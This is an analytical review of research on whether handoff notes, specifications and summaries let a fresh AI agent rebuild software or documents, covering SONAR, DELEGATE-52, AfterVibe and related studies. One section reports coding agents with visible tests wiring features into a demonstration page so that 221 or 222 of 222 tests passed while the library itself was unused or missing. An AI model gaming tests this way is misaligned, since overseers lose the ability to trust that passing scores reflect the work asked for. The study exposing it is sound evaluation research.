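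The 32 human pairs improved from 80% correct to over 90%, using about 75 fewer words with each round. The 18 pairs of models started higher, at 92%, but fell to 77%. They began with about three times as many words as the human pairs and didn't use fewer in later rounds. When the model described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. When a person described baskets to the model, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and didn't rise, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

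The transcripts suggest why. Model listeners repeated whole descriptions back and asked for confirmation even when nothing was unclear. Model speakers added new details to descriptions that had already worked. In later rounds, speakers also sometimes lost track of the task and described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers accuracy even if every description is good.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no sign of building on what the partners had already established. The accuracy figures alone are weak support for this. In follow-up runs with low or medium reasoning, pairs of models scored between 92% and 100% in every round, so they had little room to improve. The figures are also rough, because each setting had only one or two runs. Message length is better evidence, because the models kept writing long descriptions in the follow-up runs too. Another study supports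 the general pattern. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell found in 2025 that human pairs went from 78% to 96% over six rounds of a tangram game, while pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

### Practised pairs and newcomers

A short name such as "the ice skater" is efficient because both partners remember what it replaced. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested what happens when a new listener replaces the first. After six rounds, the speaker started again with a second listener, who had spent those rounds in one of four situations. Eight groups of three students took part in each situation.

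| What the new listener had done before | Words per figure, last round with the old listener | Words per figure, first round with the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the speaker | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched the speaker and the figures on video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard the conversation without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Done something else in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Speakers who had been using about 8 words needed 30 for a listener who had neither heard the conversation nor seen the figures. Pairs whose listener had heard the conversation without seeing the figures needed the most words. An executor that receives a log of the refund conversation but not the program could be in a similar position, because the log would refer to many things the executor can't inspect.

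These speakers knew that their listener had changed, and they adjusted. An agent that writes a handoff note after a long session may not adjust as well, and its note may contain names that made sense only during that session. One human speaker in the basket experiment called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which the partner understood but a newcomer could not have.

Many short names are easier to understand than that. "Stair climber", another name from the tangram games, still describes how the figure looks. Outsiders who hear a practised pair's descriptions do worse than the original listener but much better than chance. A fresh executor may therefore partly succeed with a note full of private shorthand, and the score alone won't show whether the shorthand or a missing fact caused its errors.

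Researchers can also train models to shorten their messages. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had two models play games with sets of four images. At each turn, the speaker model wrote four descriptions of the same image, and the listener model tried to identify the image from each one. The training then favoured the shortest successful description over the others. If descriptions of 7 and 12 words succeeded and those of 5 and 9 words failed, it would favour the 7-word one.

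When the trained speaker then played with people, its messages became 41% shorter over a game for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, while the listeners' success rose by 16% and 27%. By the fourth time an image came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the versions not trained on length. The training objective had to include both success and length. A speaker trained only on success achieved higher accuracy, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. One trained only on length wrote messages so uninformative that a model listener did little better than guess.

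The result is encouraging for working partners, but it doesn't show that the final messages would help an outsider, because the human listeners had been present since the first round and had seen the longer descriptions. In one game, the speaker dropped the detail "with triangle tail" after the first few turns without losing accuracy. A newcomer who saw only the last message might have needed that detail.

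Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, apply the same combination of success and cost to ordinary text. A speaker model summarizes a passage, and a listener model answers a question using only the summary. The speaker's reward is

(1 − λ) × accuracy of the answer − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much length matters. The length penalty discourages copying, but it also led the speaker to leave out small grammatical words and write in the style of a telegram. Stöpler and colleagues trained only the speaker and kept the listener fixed, which prevents the two models from drifting together into new meanings. It isn't a complete safeguard, because a speaker can still learn to exploit quirks of the one listener it always faces.

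Anand and colleagues showed how far two models can develop a private code. They used GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a different company, as the listener, and changed neither model's weights. The speaker had to describe a string of letters using only two meaningless symbols. After each round, the only feedback to both models was whether the listener had picked the right string. Each player also had a separate program that periodically rewrote the player's instructions based on the results.

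In the game with 4,096 strings, each message had 12 symbols, and the speaker and listener settled on a code that gives each letter its own block of three symbols. The listener identified 90.6% of strings that had not appeared during optimization. The right baseline is the 58.9% expected from a listener that doesn't know the code, not the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because such a listener can still notice that two blocks in a message are identical and look for a candidate with a repeated letter.

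A harder game used 216 three-letter strings and messages of only eight symbols, one too few to give each letter its own block of three. The strings can still be encoded by reading each one as a base-six number and writing that number in binary, so "kbq" becomes 142 and then "wpppwwwp". At first, the pair reached only 11.2% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for a listener that ignores the code. This was partly because the speaker used one message for several objects, a stable but inefficient arrangement also seen in Lewis's game. Anand and colleagues penalized such collisions, kept successes in the listener's memory longer, and optimized the speaker first. With these changes, only one run in ten reached high accuracy (87.8%) when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions, but all four runs did when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the listener's instructions.

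One of their checks would also be useful for testing texts. Before the repairs, they tested whether the listener was incapable of decoding the messages or just didn't know the code. The listener scored 6.0%, close to chance, without the speaker's rule and 96.8% with it. If a new executor fails to use a handoff note, an examiner can similarly supply a short glossary of the writer's names and abbreviations and run the test again. If the score jumps, the note relied on conventions the executor didn't know. Otherwise, the note probably lacks the necessary facts, or the task is too hard for that executor.

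## Deciding whether the rebuilt result matches the original

A fresh agent that rebuilds the refund feature will almost never reproduce the original code exactly. It will use different variable names, file organization and error message wording. The examiner needs a comparison rule that ignores such differences but still catches a refund marked "failed" instead of "pending". Most rules reject some good rebuilds and accept some bad ones.

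### Exact match and unit tests

Exact match never passes a wrong rebuild, and it suits targets with only one correct form, such as the strings that Maveli and colleagues asked models to restore. For software, it fails nearly every correct rebuild, because one renamed variable is enough to break the match.

Unit tests run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. Any implementation that behaves correctly on those inputs should pass, but a carelessly written test can reject a correct rebuild. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a method for turning existing code into training tasks, in which an agent writes tests by running the original program and recording what it does. An agent then reviews every check for requirements missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message, an incidental order or a particular internal structure. It replaces any such check with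 one that tests behaviour, for example by requiring the right type of error but allowing any message.

A reconstruction test needs the same review, but the standard has to be the behaviour that the developer accepted, not the page under test. If the examiner compared the refund tests with the page, they would delete the check for "pending" whenever the page omitted that rule, and the reconstruction test would not catch the omission.

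Tests also accept wrong rebuilds, because they only sample a program's behaviour. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which 29.6% of plausible fixes behaved differently from the reference fix.

Ordinary tests don't measure how code is organised, so they can miss an effect of the text. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had models recover design documents from 29 Python libraries, and an agent then rebuilt each library. The agent received either a short statement of the library's purpose or that statement plus requirements and a description of the architecture. The extra documents raised the share of hidden tests passed from 33.7% to 35.8%, which was not significant. But with them, the rebuilt libraries were divided into modules in a way that more closely matched the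 originals. The score for this match rose from 0.54 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing and superfluous modules and excludes modules the agent had to create anyway.

The test result may understate the documents' value, because 69% of runs reached the 1,000-step limit. The value of the structural gain depends on the purpose. A team that will maintain the rebuilt library alongside the old one may want the same modules in both, whereas an abstract specification is supposed to leave the choice of modules open.

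### Differential fuzzing and SONAR

Fuzzing means generating large numbers of inputs automatically. In differential fuzzing, the examiner runs the original and the rebuilt program on each input and counts how often the outputs agree. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, use it to evaluate summaries of Python functions, because few collections of code and summaries come with tests. The executor receives the summary, the function's name and parameters, and any imports. If T is the set of generated inputs, the *correctness* of the summary is

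correctness = (number of inputs t in T for which x̂(t) = x(t)) / (number of inputs in T)

This is what the report calls sufficiency. No floor is subtracted, so an empty summary could score high if the function's name reveals what it does.

Fuzzing can expose differences that nobody thought to test, but its score doesn't reflect which inputs matter most. Suppose a fuzzer draws refund amounts evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros. A rebuild without the special rule for refunds under 20 euros would differ from the original on 0.2% of inputs and score 0.998, while a single unit test with a refund of 15 euros would catch the mistake. Fuzzing also counts every difference from the original as an error, so a rebuild that fixes a bug loses points.

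SONAR's second score, *abstraction*, measures how much freedom the summary leaves the programmer. Three models each write three programs from the summary, with instructions to follow any implementation details in it and otherwise choose freely. The similarity of two programs is the average of their overlap in structure and their overlap in vocabulary. Abstraction is 1 minus the average similarity over all 36 pairs. If a summary specifies a data structure, all nine programs will tend to use it, which lowers the score.

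But a vague or wrong summary also produces varied programs. Summaries by CodeT5, a small, older model, scored higher on abstraction than those of most larger models but lower on correctness. The abstraction score is therefore informative only for summaries that also score well on correctness.

For *conciseness*, a model shortens the summary three times, and the executor rebuilds the function from each version. The score is 1 minus the largest fraction removed without changing the rebuilt program's behaviour. If the model cuts a 100-word summary to 70, 55 and 40 words, and only the first two versions preserve the behaviour, the score is 0.55. The test compares each program with the one rebuilt from the full summary, so a wrong summary can still score 1. A fourth score, *fluency*, measures how predictable the wording is to a language model and involves no rebuild.

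To check the three new scores, two of SONAR's authors compared 100 pairs of summaries for each quality. They kept only the pairs they agreed on (84 to 89 per quality) and counted how often each scorer gave the preferred summary the higher score.

| Agreement with the annotators | Correctness | Abstraction | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 96% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 60% | 77% | 79% |
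| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 51% | 76% | 62% |

Dropping the disputed pairs made the task easier for every scorer. Outside annotators would also have been more convincing. The judges may have scored lower because giving both summaries the same score counted as a miss. Still, the gap on correctness is large, and it makes sense that running the code reveals errors that reading the summary doesn't.

Dristi and Dwyer then gave models summaries of up to 100 short benchmark functions to use in other tasks and correlated SONAR's scores with the results. Values between −0.06 and 0.06 in the table are not significant.

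| What the model did with the summary | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Found the equivalent Java function | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Wrote a working Java version | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Wrote varied Java versions | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Wrote an optimized version that still worked | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Made the function faster | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| Wrote valid tests for the function | 0.41 | −0.21 |

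The correlations of 0.59, and 0.41 for Java, are partly circular because both tasks ask a model to write a working function from the summary, which is nearly what the correctness score measures, and one of the three models was SONAR's own executor. The 0.41 for writing tests is better evidence that the score predicts usefulness elsewhere. That correlation was about twice the best result of the older measures, which compare a summary with a human-written description. Abstraction hurt performance on that task, presumably because tests need specifics. Conciseness and fluency had almost no correlation with anything, so padding that annoys a human reader may not affect a model's performance.

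Replacing the executor with either of two other models hardly changed the ranking of summaries by correctness (correlations of 0.88 and 0.89). Suau and colleagues found that results depended much more on the executor, perhaps because their formulas were harder to recover than short Python functions.

### Domain-specific parsers and DELEGATE-52

Recipes and accounting ledgers can't be fuzzed because they don't run. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate comparison rule for each of 52 kinds of document, including ledgers, crystal structures and sheet music. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, tests whether models can edit such documents without damaging them.

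For most kinds of document, a parser turns the text into structured data, and a formula compares the data before and after editing. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. The formula accepts "0.2 kg" in place of "200 g" and a reordered ingredient list, but it heavily penalizes a change from 200 g of butter to 800 g. The designers chose the weights by judgement, and the parser can't detect damage to anything it doesn't extract.

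Each edit in the benchmark comes with an inverse. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If an edit would destroy information needed to reverse it, such as the original order of sections, the instructions tell the model to record that information in a separate file. The model is both writer and executor, and the intermediate files are the text. Each step runs in a new session, and Laban told VentureBeat that the models "do not know whether a task is a forward or backward step" (*Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*).

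Laban and colleagues ran ten such round trips (20 edits), starting each from the result of the previous one, and compared the document with the original after every trip. They used real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and also gave the models related files that weren't needed for the edits.

| Similarity to the original (%) | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
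| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models' weighted similarity scores fell by an average of 25% over 20 edits, and the average drop across all 19 models tested was 50%. Laban and colleagues describe the 25% as corrupted content, but the score does not strictly measure that. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same score after one round trip and were 16 points apart after ten, so a single round trip can miss large differences between models.

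Individual documents usually lost most of their content in a few sudden failures, even though the averages declined gradually. Round trips with a drop of at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included at least one such drop. The Claude models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, and alterations are harder to notice.

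The variety of edits also mattered. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87% when it repeated the same edit and its inverse ten times, but 67% when the edits varied. Once a model has produced a version it can reverse, repeating the same edit and its inverse may lose little more, so a test with one kind of edit would overstate how well documents survive ordinary work.

These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o and scored almost five times as high. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python code among strong models. It also points out that the score doesn't measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user.

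### Model judges and general similarity measures

Writing a parser for every kind of document is laborious, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace them. They applied several measures to 9,851 reconstructed documents and compared the results with the parsers' scores. GPT 5.4 as a judge matched the parsers most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.47 among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, where a poor reconstruction can't be identified simply by how much text is missing.

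Squaring these correlations shows that the judge captures about 40% of the variance for all documents and 22% for the harder ones. The paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance therefore applies only to the harder subset. On that subset, the correlation for simple overlap of characters or word sequences was close to the judge's, at about 0.40.

Overlap measures penalized harmless changes of wording or format, while judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious mistakes. For example, a ledger with one wrong amount reads just like a correct ledger. Some of the disagreement may come from parser errors, because the comparison treats the parsers' scores as correct.

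Repeating a judge's assessment doesn't solve this problem. Sas and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna rate their recovered design documents three times, and the ratings were highly consistent (a reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Luna gave higher average ratings to the short documents by Google's Gemma than to the longer ones by Alibaba's Qwen (3.48 versus 3.02 out of 5). Yet the agent's rebuilds from the two sets did not differ significantly in tests passed or in structure, although with only 29 libraries, the study could have missed a modest difference.

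A judge is still useful for requirements that are hard to turn into a test or a parser. Examiners can combine it with other checks, as Paltenghi and Chandra do in their three-part grader.

### Locating the error in a round trip

As in translation, a low score doesn't show which half of a round trip failed. If a train ticket is missing from the final ledger, the model may have dropped it while splitting the ledger or while merging the files. The second half can also undo an error made in the first, so that it doesn't appear in the final result.

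If the model instead puts the ticket in the file for office supplies, merging the files by date still returns it to its proper place, so the score is perfect even though the split was wrong. Laban and colleagues accept that their score measures how well content survives the whole cycle, not the quality of either edit on its own.

A model that returned the document unchanged would get full marks, so a judge classified 12,409 steps to check whether models were avoiding the work. Models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

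The examiner can locate an error only by inspecting the intermediate text or by holding one half of the round trip fixed. A ceiling run, for example, gives the same executor a page known to be complete.

### When the executor can see the tests

An executor that can run the tests while it works can get information from them instead of from the text. Ma and colleagues observed this in an experiment where two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rebuilt an interactive data table. The original was written with React, a framework for web interfaces, and the agents had to recreate it as a reusable library for Angular, another such framework. Their specification was the original program, which they could run and inspect. The comparison rule was a set of 222 tests of the table's behaviour.

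In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

Despite the near-perfect scores, the agents often failed to deliver what the task required. The tests had to run on a demonstration page because a table's behaviour is visible only when something displays it. In seven of the twelve runs with access, the agent built at least one of four main features, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was either unused or missing. One agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

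Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the page did use made 12 of the 29 fail. In half of the runs with access, the model was told to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". All three of Claude's pages in these runs still used the library, but only one of GPT-5.5's three did.

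The experiment involved one task and 18 runs, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. It does show that visible tests can help a lot even when the specification is complete. The original program already contained every behaviour the tests checked, yet the agents left many of them unfinished until they saw tests for them fail.

Visible tests can also supply facts missing from the text. A test called "refund stays pending when server does not answer" gives the executor a rule that the page omitted, but the page is scored as if it had included the rule. If an executor can get nearly full marks from the tests alone, the score shows little about the page.

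Holding back some tests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sas and colleagues let their agent run 30% of each library's tests and graded it on the rest. They also gave it a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests would import. Without the requirements and architecture documents, its rebuilds scored 0.77 for structure when all modules counted, which left less room for the documents to improve the score. The baseline run without the documents should therefore include the same visible tests.

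## Rebuilding software from model-written specifications

Paltenghi and Chandra ran a test similar to the refund test on 72 code changes at Meta. Developers had made each change by conversing with a coding agent, and all 72 had gone into the company's codebase. Their system, AfterVibe, writes a specification from the conversation and the new code, gives it to a second agent that has seen neither, and grades what the second agent builds.

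### How AfterVibe works

The writer receives the conversation and the diff, which lists every line added or removed. It is instructed to write three short prose passages on what the change achieves, which design decisions a rebuild must preserve, and which facts are "undiscoverable", such as thresholds and external names that nobody could infer from the existing code. It then writes a checklist of required behaviour. It may include code, identifiers and file paths only if they are essential and undiscoverable or the developer explicitly asked for them.

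One session concerned a utility that deletes leftover records when a tenant, one of the separate users of a shared system, leaves. The old version sent a delete command for every type of record, whether or not any existed, and so wasted a limited allowance of write operations. The new one scans first and deletes only what it finds. The diff runs to more than 100,000 characters, the specification to fewer than 10,000. Among its twelve undiscoverable facts is a list of status codes: 0 for a record that isn't present, 1 for deleted, 2 for a failed delete and 3 for a failed read. (The specification calls this list of four "tri-state", a slip that did the rebuild no harm.)

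A model also extracts two kinds of check from the session. It writes about ten verification conditions per task, which are yes-or-no questions about behaviour, such as whether the program counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. The model writes them from the conversation, the diff and the developer's summary, without the specification, so they can cover a rule that the specification omits. But the same model wrote the specification from much the same material, so it could omit the same rule from both. The other checks are test commands that the developer ran during the session, 1.5 per task on average. Paltenghi and Chandra first ran all the checks on the original code and kept the 72 of 81 tasks where it passed.

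The executor starts from the codebase as it stood before the change. Three graders then contribute to a score from 0 to 6:

score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of conditions met + alignment

Alignment is 1 if a model that sees the conversation, the original change and the rebuild considers the two versions equivalent, and 0 otherwise. The test grader may fix an import or a renamed function in a test, but not change what the test expects.

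For the cleanup utility mentioned earlier, the rebuild from the specification scored the full 6. The rebuild from the developer's summary passed neither of the two tests, met three of the twelve conditions and failed on alignment, so it scored 2 × 3/12 = 0.5. The summary explained scanning before deleting but didn't distinguish failed reads from failed deletes, and the executor merged the two. It also included the change of data source but not the build dependency to switch, so the program never compiled. The rebuild lost all three test points because of that one omission, and the 0.5 probably understates how much of the change the summary conveyed.

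### How much the specifications helped

| Text given to the executor | Average characters | Score out of 6 | Tasks passing tests | Tasks passing conditions | Tasks passing alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 2,129 | 4.23 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| AfterVibe's specification | 6,960 | 5.06 | 72.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

With AfterVibe's specifications, 54.4% of rebuilds passed all three graders. The average of 5.06 sounds better than that because the score gives partial credit.

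The developers wrote their summaries for reviewers who had the code in front of them, so the comparison doesn't show how well those developers would write specifications. AfterVibe's texts were also more than three times as long, but length explains only part of the gap. A shorter variant, averaging 2,117 characters, was almost the same length as the summaries and scored 4.81, keeping about 70% of the advantage. One model filled every role, which may also have contributed to the gap. The executor may work especially well from text in its own style, and the graders may favour that style.

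Paltenghi and Chandra never had an agent rebuild software without a specification, so it is unknown how well one would do. They did run the checks on three kinds of inadequate code, but no agent rebuilt anything in those runs.

| Code under test | Tasks passing conditions | Tasks passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original change | 100% | 100% |
| About half of the change removed | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Code from before the change | 0% | 58.0% |
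| Code from an unrelated task | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The first row is 100% because of how the tasks were selected. The other rows show that the conditions reliably reject missing or unrelated work but pass almost half of the partly finished changes. The tests, which make up half the score, often pass on unchanged code because many just build the program or check older features. An executor that did nothing would therefore average at least 1.7 points (58% of 3).

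A real executor with no specification would probably do better than that. It could explore the codebase, and according to the writer's prompt, the test files from the original change are already in the working directory. The data-table experiment showed that an executor can work out what to build from visible tests. If the floor is 1.7 and the ceiling is 6, AfterVibe's recovered share is 78% and the summaries' is 58%. If the floor is 3.5, the shares fall to 62% and 29%. The 0.83-point gap between the two kinds of text is the safer result because it doesn't depend on the floor.

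A smaller doubt is whether the executor saw the graders' questions. Its instructions tell it to satisfy every item in a checklist of "verification conditions", which is also the name of those questions. The phrase probably refers to the requirements in the specification, because Paltenghi and Chandra write that the executor receives only the specification and a generic instruction. If the checklist did contain the graders' questions, the scores for conditions would mean much less.

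Paltenghi and Chandra also rebuilt each change three times from the same specification and measured the overlap between the rebuilds on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both rebuilds passed averaged 0.89, pairs in which both failed averaged 0.86, and unrelated changes scored about 0.18. When a specification omits a rule, executors tend to make the same wrong guess. For example, three fresh agents might all mark a refund "failed". Agreement between rebuilds is therefore weak evidence that a specification is complete, at least when the same model produced them all. They also cite the 0.89 as evidence that the specifications leave room for different implementations, but a figure that high suggests fairly little room.

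### Leakage and repeated attempts

To measure leakage, Paltenghi and Chandra counted how many of the diff's distinctive code tokens, such as identifiers and fixed values, appeared word for word in the specification. They compared three versions of the writer's prompt.

| Prompt | Average characters | Diff length ÷ specification length | Tokens copied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for about 1,000 characters | 2,117 | 16.2 | 23.7% | 4.81 |
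| Standard | 6,960 | 5.7 | 38.6% | 5.06 |
| Keep implementation details | 11,836 | 2.8 | 62.6% | 5.55 |

Paltenghi and Chandra attribute much of the detailed version's lead to copying, because it improved most in alignment, where the grader can see the original code. The share of tasks passing alignment rose from 66% to 89%, but alignment is worth one point, so this accounts for 0.23 of the 0.49-point increase. The rest, more than half, came from the tests and conditions, which check behaviour. The extra detail seems to have helped the executor build working programs, whether by explaining more or by supplying code to copy.

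The leakage figure can't separate these two effects. A good refund page has to contain the word "pending" and the number 20, but both would count as copied tokens, and the cleanup utility's status codes are similar. One way to separate the two effects would be to remove the copied tokens that the executor could have chosen freely, such as internal function names, and rerun the rebuild.

AfterVibe can also strengthen a specification whose rebuild scored below 6. A model receives the specification, the original diff, the failed rebuild, a verification condition that the rebuild failed and the grader's reasons. It writes a complete new specification, and a fresh executor attempts another rebuild from it. After up to three rounds, AfterVibe keeps the highest-scoring version. Of the 68 tasks with complete grades, 31 entered this loop and 26 improved, which raised the average for all 68 from 5.06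 to 5.74.

Part of that rise would have occurred even if the specifications had not changed. Reruns of the same specification had an average standard deviation of 0.49 points per task. Suppose a specification scores 6 on half its runs and 5 on the other half, a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average is 5.5, but the best of four runs averages 5.94. In addition, the 31 tasks entered the loop because their first run had gone badly, and some of those runs were unlucky.

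The rewriting probably helped too. In the first round, before any selection of the best version, the 31 tasks averaged 4.68, up from 3.93. To find out how much of the gain was luck, Paltenghi and Chandra would need to rerun the unrevised specifications equally often and keep the best results. They already had three runs of each, with averages of 5.06, 4.87 and 4.99, but don't report the best of the three.

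The loop also uses the same conditions for rewriting and final scoring. If the rewriter is told that failed reads need their own count, it can add a sentence saying so, and the grader then checks for that same requirement. Scoring on conditions withheld from the rewriter would show whether the rest of the specification had improved. Paltenghi and Chandra tell the rewriter not to leak function names or file paths, but they give no leakage figure for the strengthened versions.

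### Why better documents didn't help in The Code of Theseus

The experiment by Sas and colleagues seems at first to contradict AfterVibe. Their recovered requirements and architecture documents made the structure of the rebuilt libraries more like that of the originals but barely changed the share of hidden tests passed.

The two results are compatible because the writers worked from different material. AfterVibe's writer had read the conversation and every changed line. The writer in *The Code of Theseus* had the README, the configuration files and a map of which parts of the program depend on which. For one program, the map was 8,000 tokens and the source code 85,000. Such a map shows that the refund module uses the payment module, but not that a refund becomes "pending" after two more attempts, so the documents conveyed structure because that was most of what the writer could see.

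The executors also faced different tasks. AfterVibe's executor was a frontier model adding one change to a working codebase. The executor in *The Code of Theseus* had to write a whole library, usually ran out of steps, and passed only about half of the tests it could see and run. Missing information can hardly explain failures on visible tests, so the main limit was probably the executor's skill or its step limit. Even a complete specification might therefore have raised the pass rate only slightly. The effect was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.8. Results for individual libraries ranged from a loss of 21.9 points to a gain of 24.3.

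The improvement in structure may partly come from copied names. The executor created 70% of the modules named in the documents, compared with 58% when it had no documents. A measure of whether the same functions were grouped together, regardless of names, didn't improve (0.92 without the documents and 0.88 with them). Sas and colleagues point out that documents naming more of the modules didn't produce a larger gain, which is evidence that copying isn't the whole explanation. Copied module names count as leakage only if the target is the library's behaviour and not its original architecture.

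Specifications of behaviour can help an executor that starts from scratch. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent probes how the program should behave and writes down what it finds, and another builds the program from that specification. Pass rates rose for every model tested. More thorough probing also produced more complete specifications, which led to programs that covered more of the required behaviour.

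### What the executor can find for itself

Paltenghi and Chandra explain AfterVibe's results with what they call the environmental grounding hypothesis. An agent can learn a project's naming conventions, module structure and build settings by reading the codebase, so a specification needs to be concrete only about facts the codebase doesn't contain. In the refund example, the executor can find out how the shop's program sends an email, but not that the label "failed" alarms customers.

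If the hypothesis is right, a text that only describes the codebase should add little. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested "context files", which many projects use to give coding agents standing advice and often an overview of the code. Four agents attempted 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known ones. Files that a model had written from the codebase lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, but neither drop was significant. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%. The overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

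The agents did follow the files' instructions. They used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Files written by developers did significantly better than the models' files, but their 2.4% improvement over no file was not significant. Perhaps the developers sometimes wrote down things that weren't clear from the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study of three Python projects, also found no measurable gain in correctness, though it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points.

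An incomplete specification may not lower the pass rate if the executor can work out the missing parts. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) removed sections from the specifications of five bug fixes and had the model Kimi K3 attempt the fixes in 2,700 runs. No removal measurably changed the success rate, but four of the five tasks were so easy that the model solved them at least 98% of the time. Cutting the specification to a bare description of what the user needs did make runs 29.7% more expensive on average, and 115% more expensive on one task.

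Concrete examples saved the executor the most work. Removing "given this, when that happens, then this follows" scenarios added 7% to the number of steps, while removing general statements of the same requirements had no measurable effect. When the model used little reasoning, the raw output of the failing tests saved the most work on four of the five tasks. A reconstruction test that records only success would miss these savings. They arise because the text gives the executor, in usable form, information it would otherwise have to work out.

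### Is a detailed specification just code?

Some programmers doubt that specifications can replace code. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably has to become code or something very like it, so writing it saves no labour.

Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating coding agents, which comes with a specification that users can build their own version from. The specification lists data fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes whole algorithms in pseudocode. It is a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. In her view, the specification was no longer abstract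 but still wasn't enough to build the program from.

That single attempt doesn't show whether the specification or the executor was at fault. Gonzalez answers readers who blame the choice of Haskell by arguing that agents that struggle with it can't reliably generalize beyond their training data. That may be true, but then the executor would be at fault. Her stronger evidence is YAML, a widely used data format. It has an extremely detailed specification and a public set of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to the specification.

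The grounding hypothesis answers part of the objection. Symphony's executor had no existing program to consult, so the specification had to supply everything. AfterVibe's executor had a large codebase, so a text less than a fifth as long as the diff often sufficed. A retry formula may also state a fact the executor can't discover more briefly and clearly than a paragraph would. But the hypothesis doesn't remove the labour that Gonzalez describes. Somebody still has to decide what happens when the payment server doesn't respond. In AfterVibe's sessions, the developers had already made such decisions while talking to the agent, so the writer only had to collect them.

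Another reply is that a specification can be written in code and still be more abstract than the implementation. *The Phoenix Architecture* gives the example of a rule, written in code, that decoding an encoded value must return the original. The rule applies to every encoder, whatever format it uses. It is far from sufficient, because an encoder that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. A useful specification needs enough rules of this kind to exclude the wrong programs while still allowing several right ones.

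Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, proposes that developers treat the specification as the lasting product and regenerate the code on demand. He started with a 926-word, model-written specification of a coding agent. Claude Code used it to build the agent as a single Python file, and that agent then built another from the same specification. Monperrus checked both agents by hand and found that they met the specification.

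The demonstration has no baseline for comparison, though. Models know many coding agents from their training data, so a one-sentence request for a simple agent might have produced something similar. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) has the same limitation. It presents whenwords, a software library that contains a specification and tests but no code. The library turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago", and its author has generated working versions in seven programming languages. Many existing libraries do nearly the same thing, and the tests also help the executor.

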